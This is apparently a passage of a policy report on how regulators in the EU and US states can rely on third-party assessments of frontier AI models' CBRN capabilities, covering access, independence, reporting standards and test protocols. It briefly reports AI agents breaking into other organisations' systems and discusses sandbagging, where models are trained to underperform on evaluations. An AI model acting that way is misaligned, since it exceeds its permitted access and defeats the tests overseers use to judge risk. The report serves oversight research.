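The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* considers these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over the most advanced AI.

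The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. The Commission can request any access that suits the aims of its evaluation, including access to a model's weights and source code and the same level of access that the company's employees have. It can make the company switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which would help keep CBRN questions secret. The company must also make sure that technical restrictions do not seriously obstruct the evaluation. CAISI, by contrast, depends on companies agreeing to let it test their models.

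The Commission can run an evaluation itself or appoint independent experts. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any ownership or staff the expert shares with AI companies, and any contracts the expert has had with them over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert. A company can object to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the company proves clearly and unmistakably that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria.

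In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence that the company has broken the Act and that there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. If the Commission later plans to fine the company, the company has at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. However, the regulation does not specify what the Commission should test. In a dispute about CBRN capabilities, the company could argue that the Commission's evaluators chose the wrong tasks or comparison group, and there is no agreed protocol to settle the argument.

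The first enforcement effort is about hacking rather than CBRN. Euronews reported in October that the AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said the questions addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (quoted from the Euronews report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could begin in December. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some lawyers doubt the Act applies to these incidents. The outcome could still matter for CBRN, because it may show how much evidence about outside testing the Commission expects.

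### The EU's CBRN contract

The Commission is also paying outside specialists to help fill the gap in the Code. In February, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) announced a three-year project. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the project with SecureBio and SaferAI, which works on risk management. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors.

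The group plans to hold workshops with the AI Office to produce risk models, attack scenarios and thresholds. It will then adapt existing evaluations to those scenarios, develop benchmarks where needed, help standardise how companies report CBRN risks, and test advanced models itself. It will also brief the Commission on new models, incidents and elicitation methods.

The order of the work is promising because the group will decide which attacks matter before it chooses the tests, much as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommended to CAISI. The project also covers all four domains and includes thresholds, which most public guidance avoids. However, the February announcement only describes plans, so it is not evidence that the AI Office already has a protocol.

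Even a good set of tests would not automatically bind developers, because the Code lets each company choose its own tests and risk levels. But the AI Office could give the results more weight by issuing guidance on the Act, since companies must interpret the Code in line with that guidance. It could also use the tests in its own evaluations, which would give companies a strong reason to run them first. Either approach would work better if the Office published enough about the method for companies to know how it would judge them.

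The project's members know the field well partly because some have worked with developers. SecureBio has worked with OpenAI, and Nemesys Insights with Amazon. Before appointing either as an independent expert for a formal evaluation, the Commission would have to consider any recent contracts with developers. But excluding everyone who has worked for a developer might leave very few people able to do the evaluation.

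### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires much less outside scrutiny. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a safety framework.

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines "catastrophic risk" partly in terms of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model poses such a risk if there is a foreseeable and material risk that it could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which it provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.

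The law does not define expert-level assistance, and an assessment's result could depend on the definition used. Gupta and colleagues, for example, reported material uplift in only one of the four domains that passed their test of expert-level instruction. A developer that measured the quality of a model's advice could therefore find a problem that a developer measuring uplift would miss, and both could claim to have followed the law's wording.

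SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Developers should therefore effectively use books, papers and websites as the baseline for comparison, not other chatbots. Otherwise, each new model could look harmless compared with the last one. But suppose a model takes a minute to combine facts from 50 public papers into one clear explanation that isn't available elsewhere. The law does not make clear whether the published facts count as substantially similar to that explanation, and CBRN testers would probably disagree about this.

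Under SB 53, developers set their own thresholds. They must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise the results of their assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to involve any, so a developer could comply by truthfully reporting that nobody outside the company had tested the model. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

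According to a 2025 committee analysis from the California State Assembly, an earlier, stricter draft would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, with the delay giving the new AI auditing industry time to grow. But those audits would have checked only whether developers followed their own safety protocols, so it still would not have required an outsider to test a model for CBRN risks.

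New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses a similar approach. It covers the same kind of expert-level help with CBRN weapons (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither California nor New York requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In both states, the developer remains the main judge of its own model, although the state can act if the developer breaks its legal duties.

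### Illinois's audits

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will be the first of these state laws to require outside auditors. It uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. From 1 January 2028, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. A developer that fails to get an audit could face a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

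The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit report to state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, explain any important departures, and assess the developer's internal controls. It does not require the auditor to test the model or decide whether the developer chose good thresholds.

For example, suppose two developers' models both score 85% on the same biology benchmark. The first developer's framework requires stronger safeguards above 80%, and the second's requires them above 90%, so only the first developer adds them. If both developers followed their frameworks and reported the results accurately, both could pass the audit, even though they reached opposite conclusions about equally capable models.

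Such an audit is still useful because a framework has little value if the developer ignores it, and outsiders can rarely check whether it does. The auditor will have access to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other.

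The section of the law that auditors check also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might bring auditors closer to judging the model. If a developer announced that its model posed no significant CBRN risk after running a very weak test, an auditor might have to consider whether that statement was misleading. The developer could reply that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which would be easier to argue without an accepted protocol to compare the test with. Not every auditor would be equipped to judge this, since the law requires experience of working with experts in AI safety but does not mention chemistry, biology or nuclear security.

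Both California and Illinois require developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate national standards, international standards and best practices the industry agrees on. If a standards body published a CBRN protocol, these laws would already require developers to address it, though developers might still be able to explain why they used something else. If a developer adopted the protocol in its framework, an Illinois auditor could check whether the developer had followed it, which is a much clearer question than whether the developer's own choice of test was good enough.

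## How far can a regulator rely on a third-party CBRN assessment?

Under the new laws, regulators will mostly read other people's assessments of dangerous capabilities rather than test models themselves. An assessment that finds a dangerous capability is fairly good evidence that the model has it, but a failure to find one is much harder to interpret, because the assessor may have had the wrong version of the model, too little time or a test too weak to detect one.

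The term "third-party assessment" covers several kinds of work. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an outside team may check the developer's work, test the model with its own methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. Checking can mean rerunning the developer's tests, which may reveal mistakes in how the developer ran them. It can also mean only reviewing the developer's argument and accepting the test results as given.

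Developers do not always promise to let others repeat their tests. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI's 2025 framework at 25% for third-party replication. OpenAI had committed to work with outside testers if it considered this necessary, but had not committed to having any evaluation repeated.

### What the report discloses

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, has 28 criteria in six groups. The table summarises the criteria and shows what each group lets a reader judge.

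| Group | What the report should include | What a reader can then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The threat model, the results that would reveal or rule out a dangerous capability, and a sample question | Whether the test has much to do with weapons |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, the marking criteria, and who or what graded the answers | Whether lenient marking could explain a score |
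| Elicitation | The exact model version, the active safeguards and the methods for drawing out ability | Whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak attempt |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs | Whether a small difference could be due to chance |
| Baseline | How well people did and who they were, or another comparison | Whether the score is high |
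| Interpretation | The conclusion, the results that would have overturned it, and any notable disagreements | How the scores led to the verdict |

When details are too sensitive to publish, the standard lets a developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. This suits CBRN testing well, although the reader has to trust the independent body.

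Reed and colleagues applied the list to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. Two researchers scored most of the tests separately, all three authors settled any differences, and the companies had a chance to object. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so Reed and colleagues counted only 23 in the comparison. They then took the best rating any of the three reports earned on each criterion. Together, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria and fully met eight.

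Individual tests scored much lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its version of ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long biological questions. The best-documented test in Anthropic's report met 11 of 23, and the best-documented test in Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. No report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or the conditions that would have overturned its conclusion.

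These omissions can change what a reader concludes. For o3, OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks a single correct answer. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%, which suggested no progress in virology. SecureBio later tested both in the harder format it recommends, where the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%, an improvement that a regulator who read only OpenAI's figures would have missed. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation when OpenAI released its report, so OpenAI had no reason to think it was departing from the usual method.

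Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken the harder format of the virology test and the model the easier one. Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions required planning or only recall of facts.

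Later reports have filled some of these gaps. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the computing budget for a biological design task, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 groups its biological tests by the threshold they help to assess. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card has separate sections for outside biological evaluations by SecureBio and CAISI. These particular improvements do not show that reports have improved overall. OpenAI, for example, still had no threshold for concern in its simulated laboratory test.

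Outside assessors need to be just as open about their tests. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose enough for others to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it. According to a summary by UK AISI, the Canadian institute would still allow evaluators to withhold sensitive material such as CBRN datasets.

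### What access the assessor had

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators, based on what they can do with the model and what the developer tells them about it. At AL1, the lowest level, evaluators can question the model and read its answers, and they receive minimal information. At AL2, they can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and train it further on their own data. At AL3, they also have full access to the model's internal calculations and receive comprehensive information, which can include the developer's complete test reports.

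Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might be enough for a minor update, while AL2 would suit a model with significantly greater capabilities. AL3 might suit a very large advance, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation. In their reading, the levels correspond to the EU Code's terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative". *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a Google-supported report from the British defence research institute RUSI, also calls for shared access tiers.

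A regulator cannot tell from the access level alone whether the model's safeguards were on. Charnock and colleagues include helpful-only models among the options for evaluators who can only ask questions, so two AL1 assessments could differ on this point, which matters most for measuring capability. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the launch version of the OpenAI model refused a task related to screening DNA orders, and a regulator who saw only that refusal would not have learned what the model could do. A version without refusal training achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded on the task, although its method would be inconvenient for a real attacker.

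Testers who have too little time can also miss a dangerous capability. Suppose a model gives seriously dangerous help in 1 of every 200 attempts. If the testers have time for 100 independent attempts, the chance that they see none is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. With 600 attempts, it falls to about 5%. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week, according to Charnock and colleagues, while the EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

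Extra time also lets testers design new tests, repeat failed ones, and check whether a worrying result was a fluke, which can prevent false alarms. But the developer may keep changing the model during a longer assessment, so the final report could describe a version that nobody will use.

Limited access to a model matters most when the assumed attacker has plenty of resources. A skilled team might train the model further to bring out a hidden ability, and an assessor who can only ask it questions cannot do the same. A negative result from such an assessment may reassure a regulator about beginners, but it is weak evidence about the well-resourced teams in Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold.

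### AEF-1 and SecureBio's rules

The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members assess AI systems, wrote AEF-1 to set minimum conditions for independent evaluations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its main requirements. Evaluators should at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally to examine its internal workings. They also need enough time, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and control over the evaluation's scope, its methods and how the results are presented.

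SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has published an account of how it follows the standard. It asks developers for a helpful-only version of the model and a version close to the one they will release. Its public reports disclose which versions it received and how long it had access to them. They also state whether SecureBio considered the access inadequate, so a regulator should check for that statement before relying on a negative result.

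SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no payment from others. It discloses which arrangement applied and never accepts payment that depends on the results. Developers can read a report before publication and identify confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio withholds information, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

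Other rules protect the tests. SecureBio forbids developers from training models on its questions and does not give them the answers to its private tests. It also withholds some questions from everyone and checks whether models do unusually well on the rest. It gives developers only overall scores, which makes it harder for them to train a model to pass particular questions.

AEF-1 cannot make an assessor fully independent, because it applies to one evaluation at a time. Adan and colleagues argue that an independent evaluator must also be able to repeat its tests and continue its work over the years. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, teams that designed an evaluation without controlling the computing, funding or model access it relied on had at most partial independence. The projects were not about CBRN, but SecureBio is in a somewhat similar position when it tests unreleased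 models, because it chooses the tests but relies on the developer to provide a model next time.

### A small pool of assessors

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organisations can rigorously and securely assess the most advanced models. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) also raises the problem of finding enough qualified auditors.

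SecureBio has an unusually large role in biological assessment. It tests unreleased models for OpenAI, gives CAISI access to private benchmarks, and belongs to the group that the European Commission is paying to develop CBRN risk models and tests. All three model reports that Reed and colleagues compared used variants of its virology test. Two of STREAM's eight authors work there. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio's AI team tripled during 2025, so it can probably take on more work, but its growth does not add another independent opinion.

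An assessor that relies on developers for money or access may hesitate to publish a result that could stop them from inviting it back. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers control the terms whether they pay for an evaluation or simply allow it.

SecureBio's rules protect well against the most direct kinds of pressure. A developer cannot pay more for a favourable result or delete an unfavourable one, and readers can see whether it paid. SecureBio has also published findings that are unflattering to OpenAI, reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. However, the rules do not remove SecureBio's wish to be invited back, and outsiders cannot count the assessments that never led to a public report.

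Assessors whose funding creates no conflict of interest can still make the same mistake. Suppose a developer, CAISI and the European Commission all use SecureBio's questions and find that a model is weak at an important laboratory skill. If the questions left out the hardest part of that skill, all three could be wrong for the same reason, even though their results would look like three confirmations. A regulator should therefore ask which tests each assessor used before treating their agreement as strong evidence.

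According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to a different arrangement, in which independent evaluators would work inside the companies with privileges similar to those of employees. This could solve many of the access problems, but the evaluators would depend even more on the companies, and disputes over publishing findings have already begun.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends contracts that cover access, security, conflicts of interest and legal protection, so that a company cannot easily restrict access once evaluators find something worrying. It also suggests rotating evaluators before they become too close to a company. Rotation is sensible but may be difficult in CBRN work if only a handful of teams have the necessary expertise.

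Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. Assessors would then depend less on any one developer for income. The industry would still be paying, so the fund's independence would depend on who chose the assessors.

### Checking Anthropic's verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1

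Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2, its threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Outside reviewers examined the published evidence and agreed that the model is probably below the threshold, but they had three main objections to how Anthropic reached its conclusion.

The verdict depended heavily on the judgement of a few people. The reviewers thought that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important evaluations, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had good reason to consult experts, because they can notice poor judgement that a benchmark would miss, but a small panel leaves a lot of uncertainty. If all three chemical experts found a model unhelpful, and they were a random sample of such experts, the result would still be compatible, at the usual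 95% level, with up to 63% of experts finding it helpful. With ten unanimous experts, the limit would fall to about 26%.

The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had given the model too little computing power in one automated test, an RNA design task. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on tool use, a specialised processor and one million tokens. The reviewers estimated that the humans had received 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model.

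They based this partly on cost. A million tokens from Fable 5.1, a related Anthropic model, cost $50, while scientists in the field earn about $150 to $250 an hour. On those figures alone, the human time would cost 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens. The processor would add to the model's costs and narrow the gap. Even equal spending would not prove the test was fair. It would be more useful to know whether the model's score rises with a larger budget, and the reviewers asked Anthropic either to publish this or to justify the limit.

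Their last objection was that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had let outsiders examine a similar version for other risks, such as the model acting autonomously. An outsider may still have tested the model for chemical and biological risks, since CAISI's results are often confidential. But the public verdict was based on Anthropic's own account of its evidence. The reviewers could check whether the conclusion followed from that account, but not whether the account was complete.

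At a minimum, they wanted an outside assessor to see all the non-public evidence, ask questions and publish a conclusion. METR has shown that such an assessor can disagree with the developer. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material but concerned a risk other than CBRN, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

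The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not done so. According to the article, Anthropic also says its models may give significant uplift to relevant attackers but do not meet the reworded novel-weapons threshold. A regulator told only that a model was below the threshold could easily assume that it gave such attackers little help.

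### SecureBio's own report on GPT-5.5

SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gives outsiders much more to examine. SecureBio had access to two early versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, at most six working days. The external filters were off, but the model could still refuse requests.

SecureBio ran four sets of questions on the later version:

| Test | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical problems in virology laboratories | 52.0% |
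| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common molecular biology methods | 56.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with especially worrying pathogens | 64.7% |
| World Class Bio | Knowledge held by only a handful of experts | 53.2% |

The model outscored every human expert on the first three tests. It beat all but one on World Class Bio, and that expert had answered only two questions.

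The model also worked on computer-based tasks, such as writing code for a laboratory robot and using specialised software to design proteins. It performed well on many of these but refused much of the protein design work, so SecureBio had too few answers to draw firm conclusions.

Three scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience in virology and microbiology, spent about 22 hours questioning the two versions. They judged the scientific reasoning strong. When one of them described the aim of a research project and the samples available, the model proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished study. It also misread some published papers and defended its mistakes until the scientists corrected it.

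SecureBio concluded that the versions it tested regularly steered dangerous requests towards safer answers, as earlier OpenAI models had. But it had not systematically tested whether a determined user could defeat the safeguards, and it considered the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning a critical concern. These findings are useful, but they do not establish whether the model reaches OpenAI's High or Critical threshold, so a regulator would still need OpenAI to explain how it classified the model.

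The results also apply only to the versions SecureBio tested. SecureBio later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World Class Bio, about nine points above GPT-5.5. This implies that GPT-5.5 scored roughly 59%, compared with 53.2% for the early version in April. SecureBio does not explain the gap in its summary, but changes to the model before its release could have caused it. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that a finding apply only to the version and conditions the assessor examined, and that it be reviewed after each update.

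### What follows for a regulator

Third-party results often cannot be compared across developers. The Frontier Model Forum attributes this partly to the lack of technical standards for capability evaluations. In recent assessments, for example, SecureBio measured how much biology OpenAI's models know and what they can do with it. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) cites an analysis of Grok 4.6 by LatchBio, which used its own benchmarks. xAI reports that the model was the best in one of them at refusing hazardous tasks while still completing routine work. Both assessments could be accurate, but a regulator could not use them to decide which company's model is more capable of helping an attacker.

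Results from a single assessor are easier to compare, especially if it ran the same tests on several companies' models and reported how often each refused. A regulator still has to check whether the models were tested under the same settings. GPT-5.5 had a lower refusal score than GPT-5.4, but SecureBio could not draw a clear conclusion from the difference because the external filters had been on for one model and off for the other.

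Developers may also be able to choose a lenient assessor, because they usually select who assesses their models. There is no public evidence that a developer has done this to hide a CBRN risk. Even with honest assessors, a developer could privately hire several teams and publish only the most favourable report. If five competent teams each had an independent 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability, there would be a 67% chance that at least one missed it (1 − 0.8⁵). A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring the developer to list every assessment it commissioned, including any that it ended early.

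Official approval of assessors would only partly help. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026 California passed SB 813, which lets the state recognise organisations that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers do not have to hire a recognised organisation. The law sets conditions for the organisations but no common CBRN test, so one recognised assessor could still choose easier tasks than another.

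A regulator who doubts a favourable result has no agreed test or score to cite. No standard protocol exists, and none of the three 2025 model reports specified what would have overturned its conclusions. These documented gaps would probably make a formal challenge difficult, but this is an inference, since no public dispute has yet tested the point for CBRN. The regulator could still object that an assessor used the wrong model version, allowed too little time or drew a conclusion that the evidence did not support, as METR did. Its case would be weaker if it accepted all the measurements but thought the tasks too easy or the threshold too high.

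The Illinois law shows the limits of audits that check only whether a developer followed its own procedures. People may still take a clean audit as proof that a model is safe, but this is also an inference, since the first audits are more than a year away.

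## Should a standard protocol be set now?

An agreed test would give regulators something to cite in a dispute, but it could also lock in a poor method for years. SecureBio and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security want governments to standardise capability tests, while the Frontier Model Forum and NIST put more emphasis on improving testing practices. The two sides disagree mainly about timing, since the Forum also accepts that the lack of standards makes results hard to compare.

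### The case for an early standard

SecureBio wants standard tests because they would make scores comparable between models and over time. Without a common test, a government that sees scores jump can't tell whether the new model is much more capable or the tester changed the method.

SecureBio uses the restriction on Anthropic's Fable to show what happens without preparation. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and the company withdrew it worldwide. The department later lifted the restriction. SecureBio thinks improvising like this would be far more dangerous in biology, where the risk is harder to measure and dangerous ability will probably emerge gradually. That is a good reason to prepare early, but gradual emergence also makes the standard harder to write, because there may be no obvious place to set the threshold.

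The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) called for a standard set of ready-made tests, starting with capabilities that could lead to a pandemic. The government or an outside organisation would supply the tests so that developers would not each have to invent their own. The center expected this to be fairer to developers, make their methods more uniform and give others confidence that every evaluation had met a common standard. Experts could also review and update one central set, which should be easier than persuading every company to replace its own tests.

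The proposal concerned specialised AI models that predict or generate biological sequences and structures, not general-purpose chatbots. Developers could reuse existing performance tests for some of these models, because a public collection already held 217 sets of laboratory measurements to check predictions against. However, the center acknowledged that building automated tests for such varied models would be difficult. Its arguments about fairness and updating apply equally to chatbots, but chatbot testers would have to start with weaker evidence because they have no similar collection of measurements showing when a model's advice made someone more dangerous.

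### The case for improving practice first

The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluation science, best practice and tools to advance "in parallel to longer-term standards". It expects this to build trust and let developers adapt their risk management more easily. NIST was similarly cautious when it published its draft on benchmarks in January 2026, asking readers which of the draft's practices were already established and which were still emerging. NIST has good reason to keep its guidance voluntary while it still needs to ask this.

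*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) warns against requiring assessments that lack a sound theory or rigorous methods. It calls for more precise threat models and more realistic, better-controlled experiments. A compulsory test could harm safety work if it took scarce experts away from more useful evaluations.

For example, suppose in 2024 a regulator had required every model to score below human experts on ProtocolQA, the benchmark about faulty laboratory protocols. The rule would soon have flagged leading models, because OpenAI's o1-preview scored slightly higher than the experts. But the regulator would not have known whether any of those models could help a beginner succeed in a laboratory.

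The weakness of this position is that it sets no date and gives no way to tell when practice is good enough. The Forum's members are the companies that a standard would bind, so they have a reason to prefer a slower process, though that doesn't make their argument wrong. The law is moving faster, as the EU already requires standardised protocols and Illinois's audits begin in 2028. Until someone writes a common test, each developer decides how to test its own models.

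### How a fixed test could stay useful

Models improve so quickly that a fixed test may soon be too easy. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an outside expert's study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) expects static safety benchmarks to become obsolete. Vanschoren cites a recommendation that authorities update capability benchmarks and thresholds every six months, and suggests extending it to safety benchmarks. A protocol could allow for such updates by giving each version of a test a number and an expiry date. A law could then refer to the current version and would not need amending each time the test changed.

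Testers would have to run the old and new versions on some of the same models, or they would lose the comparison over time that SecureBio wants. If several models that scored about 80% on the old version scored about 50% on the new one, a later model that scored 60% on the new version would probably be an improvement on them. This seems workable for question sets, but it would be much harder for laboratory trials, which can take more than a year to organise and run.

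Developers might also train their models on the test. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, says models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn the test rather than the subject. Scale therefore held back the data for DualChem, its chemistry benchmark. NIST is trying a similar approach in a programme it launched in July 2026, which grades models on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start with models that process images as well as text, so it isn't a CBRN test.

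In CBRN testing, developers may benefit from a low score. Vanschoren warns of "strategic underperformance". A developer could in principle train its model to fail known questions without removing the underlying ability. Questions the developer has never seen would help expose this. But if the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer may be able to record the questions testers send. A protocol would therefore need rules about logging, and testers would still have to replace some questions regularly.

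Another objection is that people may treat a pass as proof of safety. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. The risk would grow if a good result brought legal benefits. SecureBio, for example, proposes liability protection for developers that submit their models for testing and fix the problems testers find. Under such a scheme, a weak test could leave the public with a dangerous model and less chance of compensation.

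A protocol could require assessors to report the uncertainty in a result, not just "pass" or "fail". Suppose the limit on a biology test is 58% and a model scores 50%. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%, so the model's true score might be above the limit. With 400 questions, the interval runs from about 45% to 55%, which is entirely below it. If the rule requires the whole interval to be below the limit, a developer can't pass by running a test too small to tell whether the model exceeds it.

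Even a narrow interval doesn't show that the questions are relevant to weapons. The assessor would also have to state what the test left out, such as hands-on laboratory skill or the difficulty of getting materials. Regulators would still need to make a yes-or-no decision, but they would know more about the evidence behind it.

With a single method, assessors can also make the same mistake for every model. The best reply is a common core that every assessor runs the same way, plus time for assessors to use their own methods. According to the Frontier Model Forum, repeating a test can uncover biased scoring and surprising sensitivity to small changes in a prompt, while independent methods can show whether the conclusion holds up.

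SecureBio's open-ended questioning of GPT-5.5 shows why the free testing matters. A fixed set of questions could easily have missed how well the model proposed experiments and how it defended its mistakes. However, regulators may pay attention only to the core score because it is the easiest to compare. Assessors could reduce this risk by reporting their most worrying finding from the free testing beside the score.

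These replies make a reasonable case for a common core in biology and chemistry, where testers already have many questions to draw on. They are less convincing for radiological and nuclear risks, where there are few public tests to standardise. They also leave open how to choose a limit such as 58%. That choice will remain a judgement until researchers can connect scores to what people can do in practice.

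### Who would set the standard and run the tests

Several recent proposals differ on who should assess models. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to do it, separate from the agency that sets the standard. A second proposal from the Federation, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), recommends a federal body that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, prefers a market of licensed private auditors.

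Virginia has ordered a study of "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would check AI systems against standards. Vanschoren's study instead addresses which models the EU should classify as posing systemic risk.

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who assesses | Main gap for CBRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research centres (Federation of American Scientists) | Security agencies | Federally funded research centres | Written for tests of hacking ability |
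| Clearinghouse (Federation of American Scientists) | A federal body sets minimum standards for auditors | Accredited auditors whom the body assigns | Accrediting an auditor does not provide a test |
| Licensed auditors (Belfer Center) | Government sets the outcomes, and NIST or its AI centre the technical standards | Private auditors with a licence | The technical standards do not exist yet |
| Verification organisations (Virginia) | Under study | Independent private bodies | Covers injury and property damage in general |
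| Two triggers (Vanschoren) | A group of experts from several fields | Not specified | Meant for classifying models, not for approving releases |

The research centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, which protects their independence from AI developers. The proposal names centres with experience in AI and cybersecurity, including MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The obvious equivalents for nuclear weapons are the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, but they work for the NNSA, which leads the government's nuclear testing of models. If the NNSA wrote the test and its own laboratories ran it, the separation the Federation wants would be weak.

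The Belfer Center's proposed market could grow faster than a small group of government laboratories, and the center eventually wants to extend it abroad through treaties and shared technical standards. But it would let developers choose a lenient auditor. The Federation's clearinghouse would prevent this by assigning the auditors itself, and voluntary fees from companies would fund it. The two ideas would work well together, though a company that disliked the arrangement could presumably decline to join.

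Virginia's plan is at a much earlier stage. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) calls for a study of whether such a framework is feasible and what effect it would have. The study received $25,000, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists 1 November 2026 as the deadline for the commission's report. SecureBio describes the framework under study as voluntary, with a seal of approval for companies that comply. A seal could encourage companies to seek testing, but its value for CBRN evaluation would depend on the standards behind it.

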